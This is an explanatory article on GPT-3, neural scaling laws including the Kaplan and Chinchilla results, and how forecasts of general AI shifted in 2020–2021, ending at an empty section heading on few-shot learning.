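# GPT-3, the scaling hypothesis and the first shortening of AGI forecasts, 2020–2021

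## Forecasts of general AI before May 2020, and the basic terms

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues text. The San Francisco company OpenAI described it in a paper on 28 May 2020. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2, with much the same design. Four months earlier, OpenAI researchers had published measurements showing that the prediction errors of such models fall along a smooth curve as the models grow. GPT-3's errors stayed close to this curve, and it could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its input.

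Some forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved their dates earlier because they took GPT-3's results as evidence for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making simple neural networks much larger, with more data and computing power, is enough to produce general intelligence. Others saw no reason to change their forecasts, and some took GPT-3 as evidence that AGI would not arrive soon.

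### What the forecasts were about

AGI usually means an AI system that matches people across most intellectual or economically valuable tasks. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forecasters interpret "most" differently, and whether a system that could do all office work but no manual work would qualify depends on how one counts.

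Transformative AI is a looser target, defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, with several ways to qualify. One was AI that could do, at a cost similar to human labour, the tasks that account for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Another was AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some world-changing technology. AI of this second kind would count even though it might be useless outside the laboratory, so transformative AI could arrive well before AGI.

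The meaning of "high-level machine intelligence", a term used in surveys of researchers, has changed. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) used a stricter definition, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. All else equal, the stricter definition should produce later dates, so a difference between the two surveys' forecasts could reflect the wording rather than a change in researchers' views.

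A forecaster's "timeline" is a probability distribution over arrival dates. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, someone in 2020 holds the beliefs in the middle column, then reads some news and adopts those in the right column.

| AGI by the end of | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| 2040 | 30% | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| 2070 | 70% | 80% |
| 2100 | 85% | 95% |

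The median is the date by which the probability of AGI reaches one half, which was 2050 before the news. The "10% by" date was 2030. The remaining 15% covers arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. People quote medians partly because an average date makes no sense if AGI might never come. The news shifts ten percentage points from after 2100 into the 2020s. This doubles the chance of AGI within the decade, but the median, interpolated between the rows, moves only to about 2045.

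Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, which Open Philanthropy later restated as at least 10% by 2036. The forecast covered only the chance of an early arrival, so it was consistent with a median arrival date of 2050 or of 2150.

### What a language model does, and how researchers measure it

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The method starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so that common words get a token of their own and rare words break into several. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given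 everything before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

The calculation is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 has 175 billion. The parameters start with random values. The training program runs through a large body of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable.

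Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or roughly 10²⁰ operations. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates the training compute of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that drew many researchers to neural networks. Its makers trained it on two graphics chips for five to six days. Each chip had a peak speed of 0.00158 petaflop/s, and OpenAI assumed that it achieved a third of that. The total is 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, or about 0.006 petaflop/s-days.

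Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss on a test text is the average over all its tokens. Natural logarithms give a loss in nats and logarithms to base 2 give bits, so dividing nats by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) converts them to bits. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits. Researchers also report perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss, which is 10 for this model.

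In the widely read 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen concludes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to about 1.73, but the two figures are in different units. The 3.3 is in bits, because Branwen computed it as the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of about 10, while the 1.73 comes from an OpenAI formula in nats. In nats, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73. Even that comparison is rough, because the two losses come from different test texts.

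### What researchers expected

Before 2020, most AI researchers seem to have thought that general AI would require new ideas, though the evidence for this is largely indirect. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that many of the people he had spoken with assumed that progress would come through "a very large number of highly specialized insights". He connected this assumption with a view of the brain in which each ability, such as reading papers or designing experiments, runs on a different algorithm. If that view is right, success at one task is little evidence that the next will be solved. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, whose combined forecast reached 50% only after 45 years, is consistent with this attitude, though respondents may have had other reasons for expecting a late date.

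Even people with shorter timelines expected that general AI would need some new ideas. Karnofsky relied on a small group of young researchers, including Dario Amodei, who later worked on GPT-2. They had listed "core open problems" in AI and could easily imagine, though they were far from certain, that progress on a few of them would let machines outperform people in many fields. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), plus perhaps one to three further breakthroughs of similar scope, would be enough. He also thought that unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), which was later used to train GPT-2 and GPT-3, might prove hard enough to slow the whole field dramatically.

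A minority had long reasoned from hardware instead. They estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then projected the falling price of computing to find when a machine of equal power would become affordable. In the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the work of the retina. He multiplied this by roughly 100,000 to account for the brain's larger size, which gave 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, also working from the growth of computing power, forecast human-level AI for 2029. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a probability distribution for its arrival with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025.

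The weak step in the hardware forecasts is the last one, from having a fast enough machine to knowing what to run on it. Karnofsky gave this kind of extrapolation little weight, noting that computers might already have matched the brain's processing power by 2016 without general AI having appeared. Branwen recalls a similar reaction in 2004, when the idea "smacked of numerology" because there was no general algorithm that improved simply with more computing power.

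### What had changed by the end of 2019

In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the training compute of the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown 300,000-fold, whereas doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced a sevenfold increase. Better chips contributed, but the main cause was that researchers had found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The largest projects still used hardware costing only single-digit millions of dollars, so OpenAI saw room for several more years of growth. This mattered to forecasters because the old hardware arguments were based on the assumption that computing power for AI would grow at about the pace of Moore's law. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a first impression that powerful AI "is closer than we think".

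The trend did not last, however. A 2021 post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017. Had compute doubled every 3.4 months, it would have doubled nine times between the two. Anyone who had shortened their AGI timeline in 2018 by extrapolating OpenAI's trend had a reason to lengthen it again.

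GPT-2, released in February 2019, was a candidate for the missing general algorithm. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, but it could answer questions about a passage, summarise and translate a little, with no training aimed at those tasks. Radford and colleagues attributed this to the variety of the text. For example, some web pages quote a French phrase and then give the English, so a model has to translate to predict the English well.

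GPT-2's results were uneven. It scored 63% on a test that asks for the last word of a passage, where the earlier record was 59% and people score more than 95%. Its English-to-French translation was slightly worse than word-for-word substitution. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) mentions GPT-2 stories in which fires burn under water. The comparison across model sizes was more relevant to forecasts. Radford and colleagues trained four versions, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better on most tests. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the loss per word fell from 3.62 nats for the smallest model to 2.86 for the largest. OpenAI expected more data and compute to bring further gains, but a thirteenfold range of sizes was a weak basis for guessing how models a hundred times larger would perform.

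A month later, the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton made a historical case for scale. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years the methods that won were general ones able to use ever more computation, above all search and learning. His examples were chess, where a program using massive search beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, researchers built in their own understanding of the problem and gained from it in the short term, but then lost to a simpler method that used more computing power. Within a week, the roboticist Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity was still involved, since people design the structure of the networks. Sutton had partly conceded this by acknowledging that modern vision networks build in convolution, a human idea about how images work. He gave no dates, and his argument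 about which methods eventually win is compatible with general AI being a century away.

OpenAI was meanwhile acting on a stronger version of the view. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that the company had changed its legal structure, partly to raise more capital for building AGI.

### Chronology, January 2020 to December 2021

- **23 January 2020:** OpenAI researchers post their paper on scaling laws for language models.
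- **February 2020:** Microsoft introduces Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters.
- **May 2020:** Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, report a 44-fold fall since 2012 in the compute needed to match AlexNet.
- **28 May 2020:** OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.
- **11 June 2020:** OpenAI invites requests for access to GPT-3 through an online interface.
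- **18 September 2020:** Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy posts the draft biological anchors report, a forecast of transformative AI based on the brain's computing power.
- **22 September 2020:** Microsoft announces an exclusive licence to GPT-3.
- **28 October 2020:** OpenAI researchers post scaling laws for images, video and mathematics.
- **30 November 2020:** The organisers of CASP, a protein-structure prediction contest, announce the results of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2.
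- **5 January 2021:** OpenAI announces DALL-E, which draws pictures from captions, and CLIP, which matches pictures with text.
- **29 June 2021:** GitHub previews Copilot, a programming assistant that runs on OpenAI's Codex.
- **7 July 2021:** OpenAI researchers post the Codex paper.
- **18 November 2021:** OpenAI ends the waiting list for GPT-3.
- **8 December 2021:** DeepMind describes Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

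## How prediction error falls with model size, data and computing power

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) covered models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, a range of about two million to one, compared with a thirteenfold range for GPT-2's four versions. On logarithmic axes, the models' losses fell along nearly straight lines, with no sign of bending at the upper end. A straight line on such axes represents a power law, L = (k/x)^α, where L is the loss, x is the quantity that grows, such as the number of parameters, and k and α are fitted constants. Each doubling of x lowers the loss by the same percentage. Forecasters could extend these lines to estimate the losses of models not yet built.

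### An earlier result from Baidu

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar lines just over two years before. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They took subsets of each training set, starting with a tiny fraction and roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the model that did best on each subset. The work took about 50 years of processor time. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data.

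"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" (2017) reported exponents of 0.07 to 0.35 across most tasks, and about 0.066 for models that predict words, while most theoretical work had predicted 0.5 or 1. The paper concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much. It also found that a better network design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If that holds generally, a better design reduces error by a fixed percentage, while increasing scale keeps reducing error for as long as someone funds it.

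### The three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues worked with transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2. Their training text was an enlarged version of GPT-2's, with about 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the size of the model, the amount of text (down to 22 million tokens) and the shape of the network. Shape had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few per cent when they varied the ratio of width to depth fortyfold and kept the number of parameters fixed.

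"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gives three fitted formulas for prediction error, one each for model size, data and computing power. Each formula holds when the other two quantities are not the limiting factor. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents.

| What grows | Fitted loss, in nats per token | Growth needed for 10% lower loss | Growth needed for half the loss |
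|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 4 times | about 9,100 times |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 3 times | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 8.2 times | about 1 million times |

The large constants are the values at which each formula would give a loss of 1 nat. They depend on how the researchers split text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more. To cut the loss by a tenth, compute must grow by a factor of 0.9^(−1/0.050), or about 8.2. The next tenth requires another factor of 8.2, so a 19% fall takes about 68 times the compute. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that when exponents are small, large multiples of compute can produce only modest reductions in loss.

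The compute formula assumes that the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the adjustments to the parameters, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73, so the number of tokens grew only as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on 1.9 times as many tokens.

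"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that larger models learned more from each token. Training a large model and stopping while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach was therefore a better use of computing power than training a small model until it stopped improving. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". It found that data needed to grow more slowly than model size, and noted that Hestness and colleagues had found the reverse.

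### GPT-3 on the curve

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), tested the compute law well beyond the range in which Kaplan and colleagues had fitted it. OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. For the largest, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion is about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The trend continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. The curve in the paper is

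loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days and the loss in nats per token. For GPT-3, 3,640^(−0.048) is 0.675, and 2.57 × 0.675 gives 1.73. The January formula gives 1.76 for the same compute. The comparison is rough, because GPT-3 learned from a different mix of text and could look back over twice as many tokens, but an extrapolation that lands this close is good evidence for the law.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen extended the calculation to a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, or 3.64 million petaflop/s-days. The formula gives a loss of 2.57 × 0.484, or 1.24, which is 28% lower than its prediction for GPT-3. Nobody had trained a model anywhere near that scale, so the figure depends on the assumption that the line stays straight.

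*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records one participant's remark that the growth of capabilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Several other participants expected the trends to continue for much larger models. Kaplan and colleagues had compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, but they cautioned that they had no solid theory of why the formulas held, which made it difficult to determine when to trust them.

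### The predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues also showed that their equations could not all remain true as compute grew. A model that reads D tokens once should not beat the best model trained on the same tokens for as long as is useful, so the data law sets a lower limit on the loss of any training run. If developers follow the recommended division of compute, the number of tokens grows slowly, and this limit falls only as about C^(−0.03), while the compute law has the loss falling as C^(−0.05). Beyond some amount of compute, the compute law therefore predicts losses below the limit set by the data law.

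"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published in January 2020, estimated that its compute and data trends would cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. The paper described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but four months later GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute. The paper warned that small changes in the exponents could move the estimate by a factor of ten in either direction, and its rounded constants put the crossing near 100,000 petaflop/s-days. It conjectured that a model at the crossing might have extracted all the reliable information in text, so that the loss would level off there.

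Readers on LessWrong drew opposite conclusions in the summer of 2020. Some found the warning reassuring, because GPT-3 was already about as large as the equations allowed and a successor might be no better. Others replied that the crossing was very uncertain and that GPT-3 still lay on the curve, which made a late breakdown more likely than an early one. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because GPT-3's result rules out only a breakdown below 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Branwen made the figure of 1.24 conditional on the curve continuing that far "before crossing over", which would require it to hold up to 364 times the compute of the predicted crossing, well outside even the tenfold margin of error.

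### Images, video and mathematics

In October 2020 much of the same OpenAI team returned to the problem with other kinds of data. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on images, video, pictures with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. Power laws fitted all of them once the researchers added a constant:

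L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

The constant L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model grows. Henighan and colleagues interpreted it as the randomness in the data, and they interpreted the second term as what the model still has to learn. For images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, the compute fit had a constant of 3.13 nats per token and an exponent of 0.19. For 32 × 32 pixels the figures were 2.21 and 0.10, and for video they were 0.95 and 0.14.

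The smallest images were the most informative case because the researchers could follow the curve almost to its end. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the constant, and the second term kept falling as a power law throughout. It is less certain that the constant represents randomness. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so its true constant should be zero, but the compute fit gave 0.14. For language, the researchers could not estimate a constant even with GPT-3's results. The language exponent of 0.048 therefore describes the whole loss, and comparing it directly with the image exponents, which describe only the second term, would be misleading.

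These results made the scaling hypothesis more plausible, since the same design improved smoothly on very different kinds of data. They also seemed to confirm the advice to put most new compute into larger models. The best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.64 and 0.75 in every domain, which surprised the researchers. But one group produced all these figures with similar methods, so a shared error could also explain the agreement.

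Henighan and colleagues proposed a different resolution to the contradiction. As models grow, they learn more efficiently from each token, until they learn nearly as much from one reading of the text as they could from repeated readings. At that point the compute curve would bend and follow the data law, and the best ratio of data to model size might change. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the scaling “inconsistency”*, called the argument "intuitive and appealing". The argument implied that progress would slow after the bend but not stop.

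### The Chinchilla correction

For about two years developers followed the 2020 advice and trained most of the largest models on about 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3, even when the models had two or three times as many parameters. DeepMind's Gopher gave the first sign of a problem. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind's models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lay close to a straight line, but that Gopher, with 280 billion, was noticeably off it on many kinds of text. Either Gopher had been trained on too little text or the power law was failing at that scale, and it mattered which for anyone forecasting AGI from the scaling laws.

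DeepMind's next paper supported the first explanation. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In the most direct of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each, giving the smaller models more text. At every budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate model size. This best size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget. The other two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46, against 0.73 in the 2020 paper. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3.

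Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large collection of test texts. On Wikipedia articles its perplexity was 7.16 against Gopher's 7.75, a fall in loss of about 4%. On the 2020 compute curve, that improvement would have required a little more than twice the compute. They acknowledged that some test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set, so they put more weight on other tests, such as a set of exam questions on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.6%. The test was also limited by having only two comparable runs at this scale.

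Hoffmann and colleagues traced the 2020 error partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues planned most runs for the same long duration and used the losses recorded along the way as the results of shorter runs. The learning rate was still high at those points, so runs planned to end there would have reached lower losses. The method made short training look worse than it was, mostly at small budgets, and so exaggerated how quickly the best model size grows with computing power. Kaplan and colleagues had found that the learning-rate schedule made little difference to fully trained models, but they recommended stopping before that stage.

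*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found another cause. It started from Chinchilla's formula, simulated models of the sizes used in 2020, and counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had, leaving out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers). These two changes alone brought the exponent close to 0.73. Kaplan and colleagues had left the embeddings out because the lines looked cleaner without them, but the omission matters mainly for small models. One of the small 2020 models had about 0.4 million parameters by this count, plus 6.4 million in its token table. Among such models, a tenfold increase in the counted parameters is a much smaller increase in the total, so the best size appears to grow faster than it does.

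Chinchilla's main result has held up better than its details. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed the data and disputed the reported confidence intervals, one of which had placed an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas to models that all had the same ratio of text to parameters, then used them to predict the loss of models with other ratios. On average, Kaplan's formula explained 50% of the variation and Chinchilla's explained 78%. Kaplan's 2020 work is still useful, however. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data, and predicts more accurately than Chinchilla's formula in most of the paper's tests. On one collection of training runs, its error for larger models was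 about a third of Chinchilla's, though its advantage nearly disappeared at the farthest extrapolation.

Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target for every model, because that ratio minimises only the cost of training. A company that expects its model to be used heavily will train a smaller one on far more text, since a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Which parts of the 2020 inference depended on the ratio

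The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* sets out the enthusiasts' argument premise by premise, starting with the claim that developers can keep lowering the loss with more compute and data, without new ideas. The part about compute did not depend on the wrong ratio of model size to data. Chinchilla reached a lower loss than Gopher for the same compute, so the 2020 curve had, if anything, overstated the compute needed for a given loss. Each further reduction still required a large increase in compute, and whether lower loss means more ability remained a separate question.

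The part about data did depend on it. The table shows the results of both rules for Branwen's hypothetical model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute. It uses the exponents from 2020 and an interpolation from Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates.

| | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion |
| 1,000 times the compute, 2020 rule | 27 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
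| 1,000 times the compute, 2022 rule | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion |

OpenAI had collected about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3. Under the 2020 rule, a thousandfold increase in compute required about four times that amount, so text looked like a minor constraint. Under the 2022 rule, the same increase required 66 times that amount. Forecasts based on the number of parameters could be wrong for the same reason. Branwen, for example, judged from GPT-3's graphs that models would beat many benchmarks by 10 trillion parameters, but those graphs compared models trained on the same amount of text. The biological anchors report also used a scaling exponent to estimate how much training data a very large model would need.

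The predicted breakdown also came largely from the wrong ratio. If the number of tokens grows as C^0.5, the limit set by the data law falls as C^(−0.0475), almost as fast as the compute law's C^(−0.05). The two lines are then nearly parallel and do not meet at any scale a developer could reach. Readers who had dismissed the warning were right that scaling would not break down at 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but avoiding the breakdown required much more text than they had expected. The loss must still level off above zero, because no model can remove the randomness in language, but in 2020 nobody could tell from the data where that would happen.

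## What GPT-3 could do without being trained for the task

A lower loss matters to someone forecasting AGI only if it brings useful abilities. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI gave GPT-3 and seven smaller models more than 40 tests, including trivia questions, translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, without training them on these tasks. The models' only guidance was an instruction or a few solved examples in the prompt, the text that a language model continues.

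### Eight models trained on the same text

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models. The other seven had 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute grew in proportion to their size, from 2.6 petaflop/s-days for the smallest to 268 for the 13-billion model and nearly 14 times that for GPT-3. Up to 13 billion parameters, each model was about two or three times as large as the one before, but GPT-3 was more than 13 times as large as the next largest. If a score rose sharply between the last two models, nobody could tell whether it had climbed gradually across that gap.

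Unlike in GPT-2, some layers looked only at nearby tokens. Each model could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,400 words.

Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the text used in training. Another 22% came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest came from two collections of books and the English Wikipedia. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text and kept 570 gigabytes, using a program that was more likely to keep pages resembling a set of better-quality sources. Training covered Wikipedia about three times but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. About 93% of the words were English.

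### How the tests worked

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, or training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. This produced a separate model for each task. OpenAI instead kept GPT-3's parameters fixed and changed only the prompt. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contained an instruction but no examples. The one-shot setting added one solved example, and the few-shot setting added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

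LAMBADA, the test that asks for the last word of a passage, shows why examples help. A model that has only the passage cannot know that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so it gives some probability to longer continuations. The few-shot prompt made this clear by presenting 15 solved passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, followed by the one to be solved:

```
Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____. → Bob
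(more solved passages)
George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a ____. →
```

With this prompt GPT-3 got 86.4% right, compared with 76.2% when it was given no examples. The same change lowered the smallest model's score from 42.7% to 22.0%, which suggests that a model needs some ability before it can use examples.

For multiple-choice questions, OpenAI compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the possible answers. For trivia and arithmetic, the model had to write out the answer. Where a test came with a separate set of practice questions, the researchers used them to find how many examples in the prompt worked best, then used that number for the final test. The few-shot results on those tests therefore depended partly on questions outside the prompt.

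Some of the answers might also have been in GPT-3's training data, which included so much of the web. OpenAI tried to remove the test questions from the data, but a bug left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much. OpenAI therefore rescored each test using only the questions that shared no long run of words (usually 13) with the training data. Most scores barely changed. LAMBADA's fell from 86.4% to 86.0%, even though a substantial part of the test was in the training data. This method misses questions that appeared online in different words, but the results make simple memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the scores.

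### Which abilities grew smoothly and which jumped

The table gives few-shot scores for five of the eight models, as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 22.0 | 57.0 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 7.0 | 32.1 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winogrande; guessing gives 50) | 51.3 | 59.1 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 77.7 |
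| Analogies from a college entrance exam (guessing gives 20) | 30.5 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1 | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 1.4 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Adversarial inference, round 1 (guessing gives 33) | 32.1 | 32.5 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
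| Spelling a reversed word forwards | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scores in the first four rows rise steadily. On trivia, the tenfold increase in size from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters added 25 percentage points, and the slightly larger increase to 175 billion added 14. GPT-3 scored 71.2%, above the 68.0% of the best fine-tuned system, which could search 21 million documents while GPT-3 relied only on information stored in its parameters. This was GPT-3's best result on factual questions. On Natural Questions, which asks for finer detail from Wikipedia, it scored 29.9% and the same search system scored 44.5%.

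In April 2020, Bisk and colleagues pointed out that doubling the size of the best model had raised the record on LAMBADA by only 1.5 points, and concluded that making models and datasets larger was not the way forward. A month later, GPT-3 beat the record of 68.0% by 8 points without any examples and by 18 with them. Even OpenAI's 2.7-billion-parameter model, given examples, did better than the 17-billion-parameter model that held the record, so the earlier slowdown came at least partly from how researchers had posed the question.

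Arithmetic improved much more abruptly. On three-digit addition, going from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters raised accuracy by 8 points, and going from 13 to 175 billion raised it by 72. The seven smaller models' results gave little reason to expect GPT-3's score of 80%. The large difference in size between GPT-3 and the next largest model may exaggerate how sudden this rise was, but it cannot explain two-digit addition, where accuracy went from 12% to 56% when the model only doubled in size. Neither rise was predictable from the trend in loss.

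To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, the researchers searched its training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17 of them. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. But it was not applying one procedure equally reliably at every digit. If it had been, its 80% accuracy on three-digit sums would imply about 93% per digit, and so about 70% on five-digit sums. Its accuracy was about 25% on four digits and 10% on five.

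### Articles that readers took for human writing

OpenAI also tested whether people could tell the models' news articles from real ones. The researchers had each model write articles of about 200 words for 25 headlines from a news site, then showed a mixture of these and the real articles to about 80 Americans per model. Readers identified 86% correctly when the model was a deliberately bad one and 52% when it was GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. The figure for GPT-3 was also 52% in a smaller test with articles of about 500 words.

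This result drew attention because people could understand it without knowing anything about benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence of general ability than the trivia or arithmetic scores. Readers' accuracy had already fallen to 61% with the 350-million-parameter model, which could answer only one trivia question in six. Producing 200 plausible words seems much easier than knowing whether they are true, and the models had no access to the facts behind the headlines.

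### Where GPT-3 failed

GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, on WiC, a test in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The researchers tried several ways of phrasing the question, but none worked well. BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model from 2018 with about one five-hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, scored 69.6%.

GPT-3 was similarly weak at adversarial inference. This test asks whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its makers selected the questions to defeat existing models. All the models smaller than GPT-3 scored near 33%, the level of guessing. GPT-3 reached 40% in the third and last round of the test, where the best fine-tuned system scored 48%. It also did poorly on several reading comprehension tests, scoring 47% on questions from high-school English exams, where the record was 90%.

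OpenAI suggested that GPT-3's design might explain these failures. The model reads from left to right, and tasks that involve comparing two passages may suit models that can look in both directions. If so, the failures are weak evidence about the limits of scale. The researchers also raised the more basic possibility that training on next-token prediction would reach a limit, because it treats every token as equally important and gives the model no experience of the physical world. They expected developers would need to add other methods, such as learning from human feedback or from images.

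### Few-shot learning as a step towards generality

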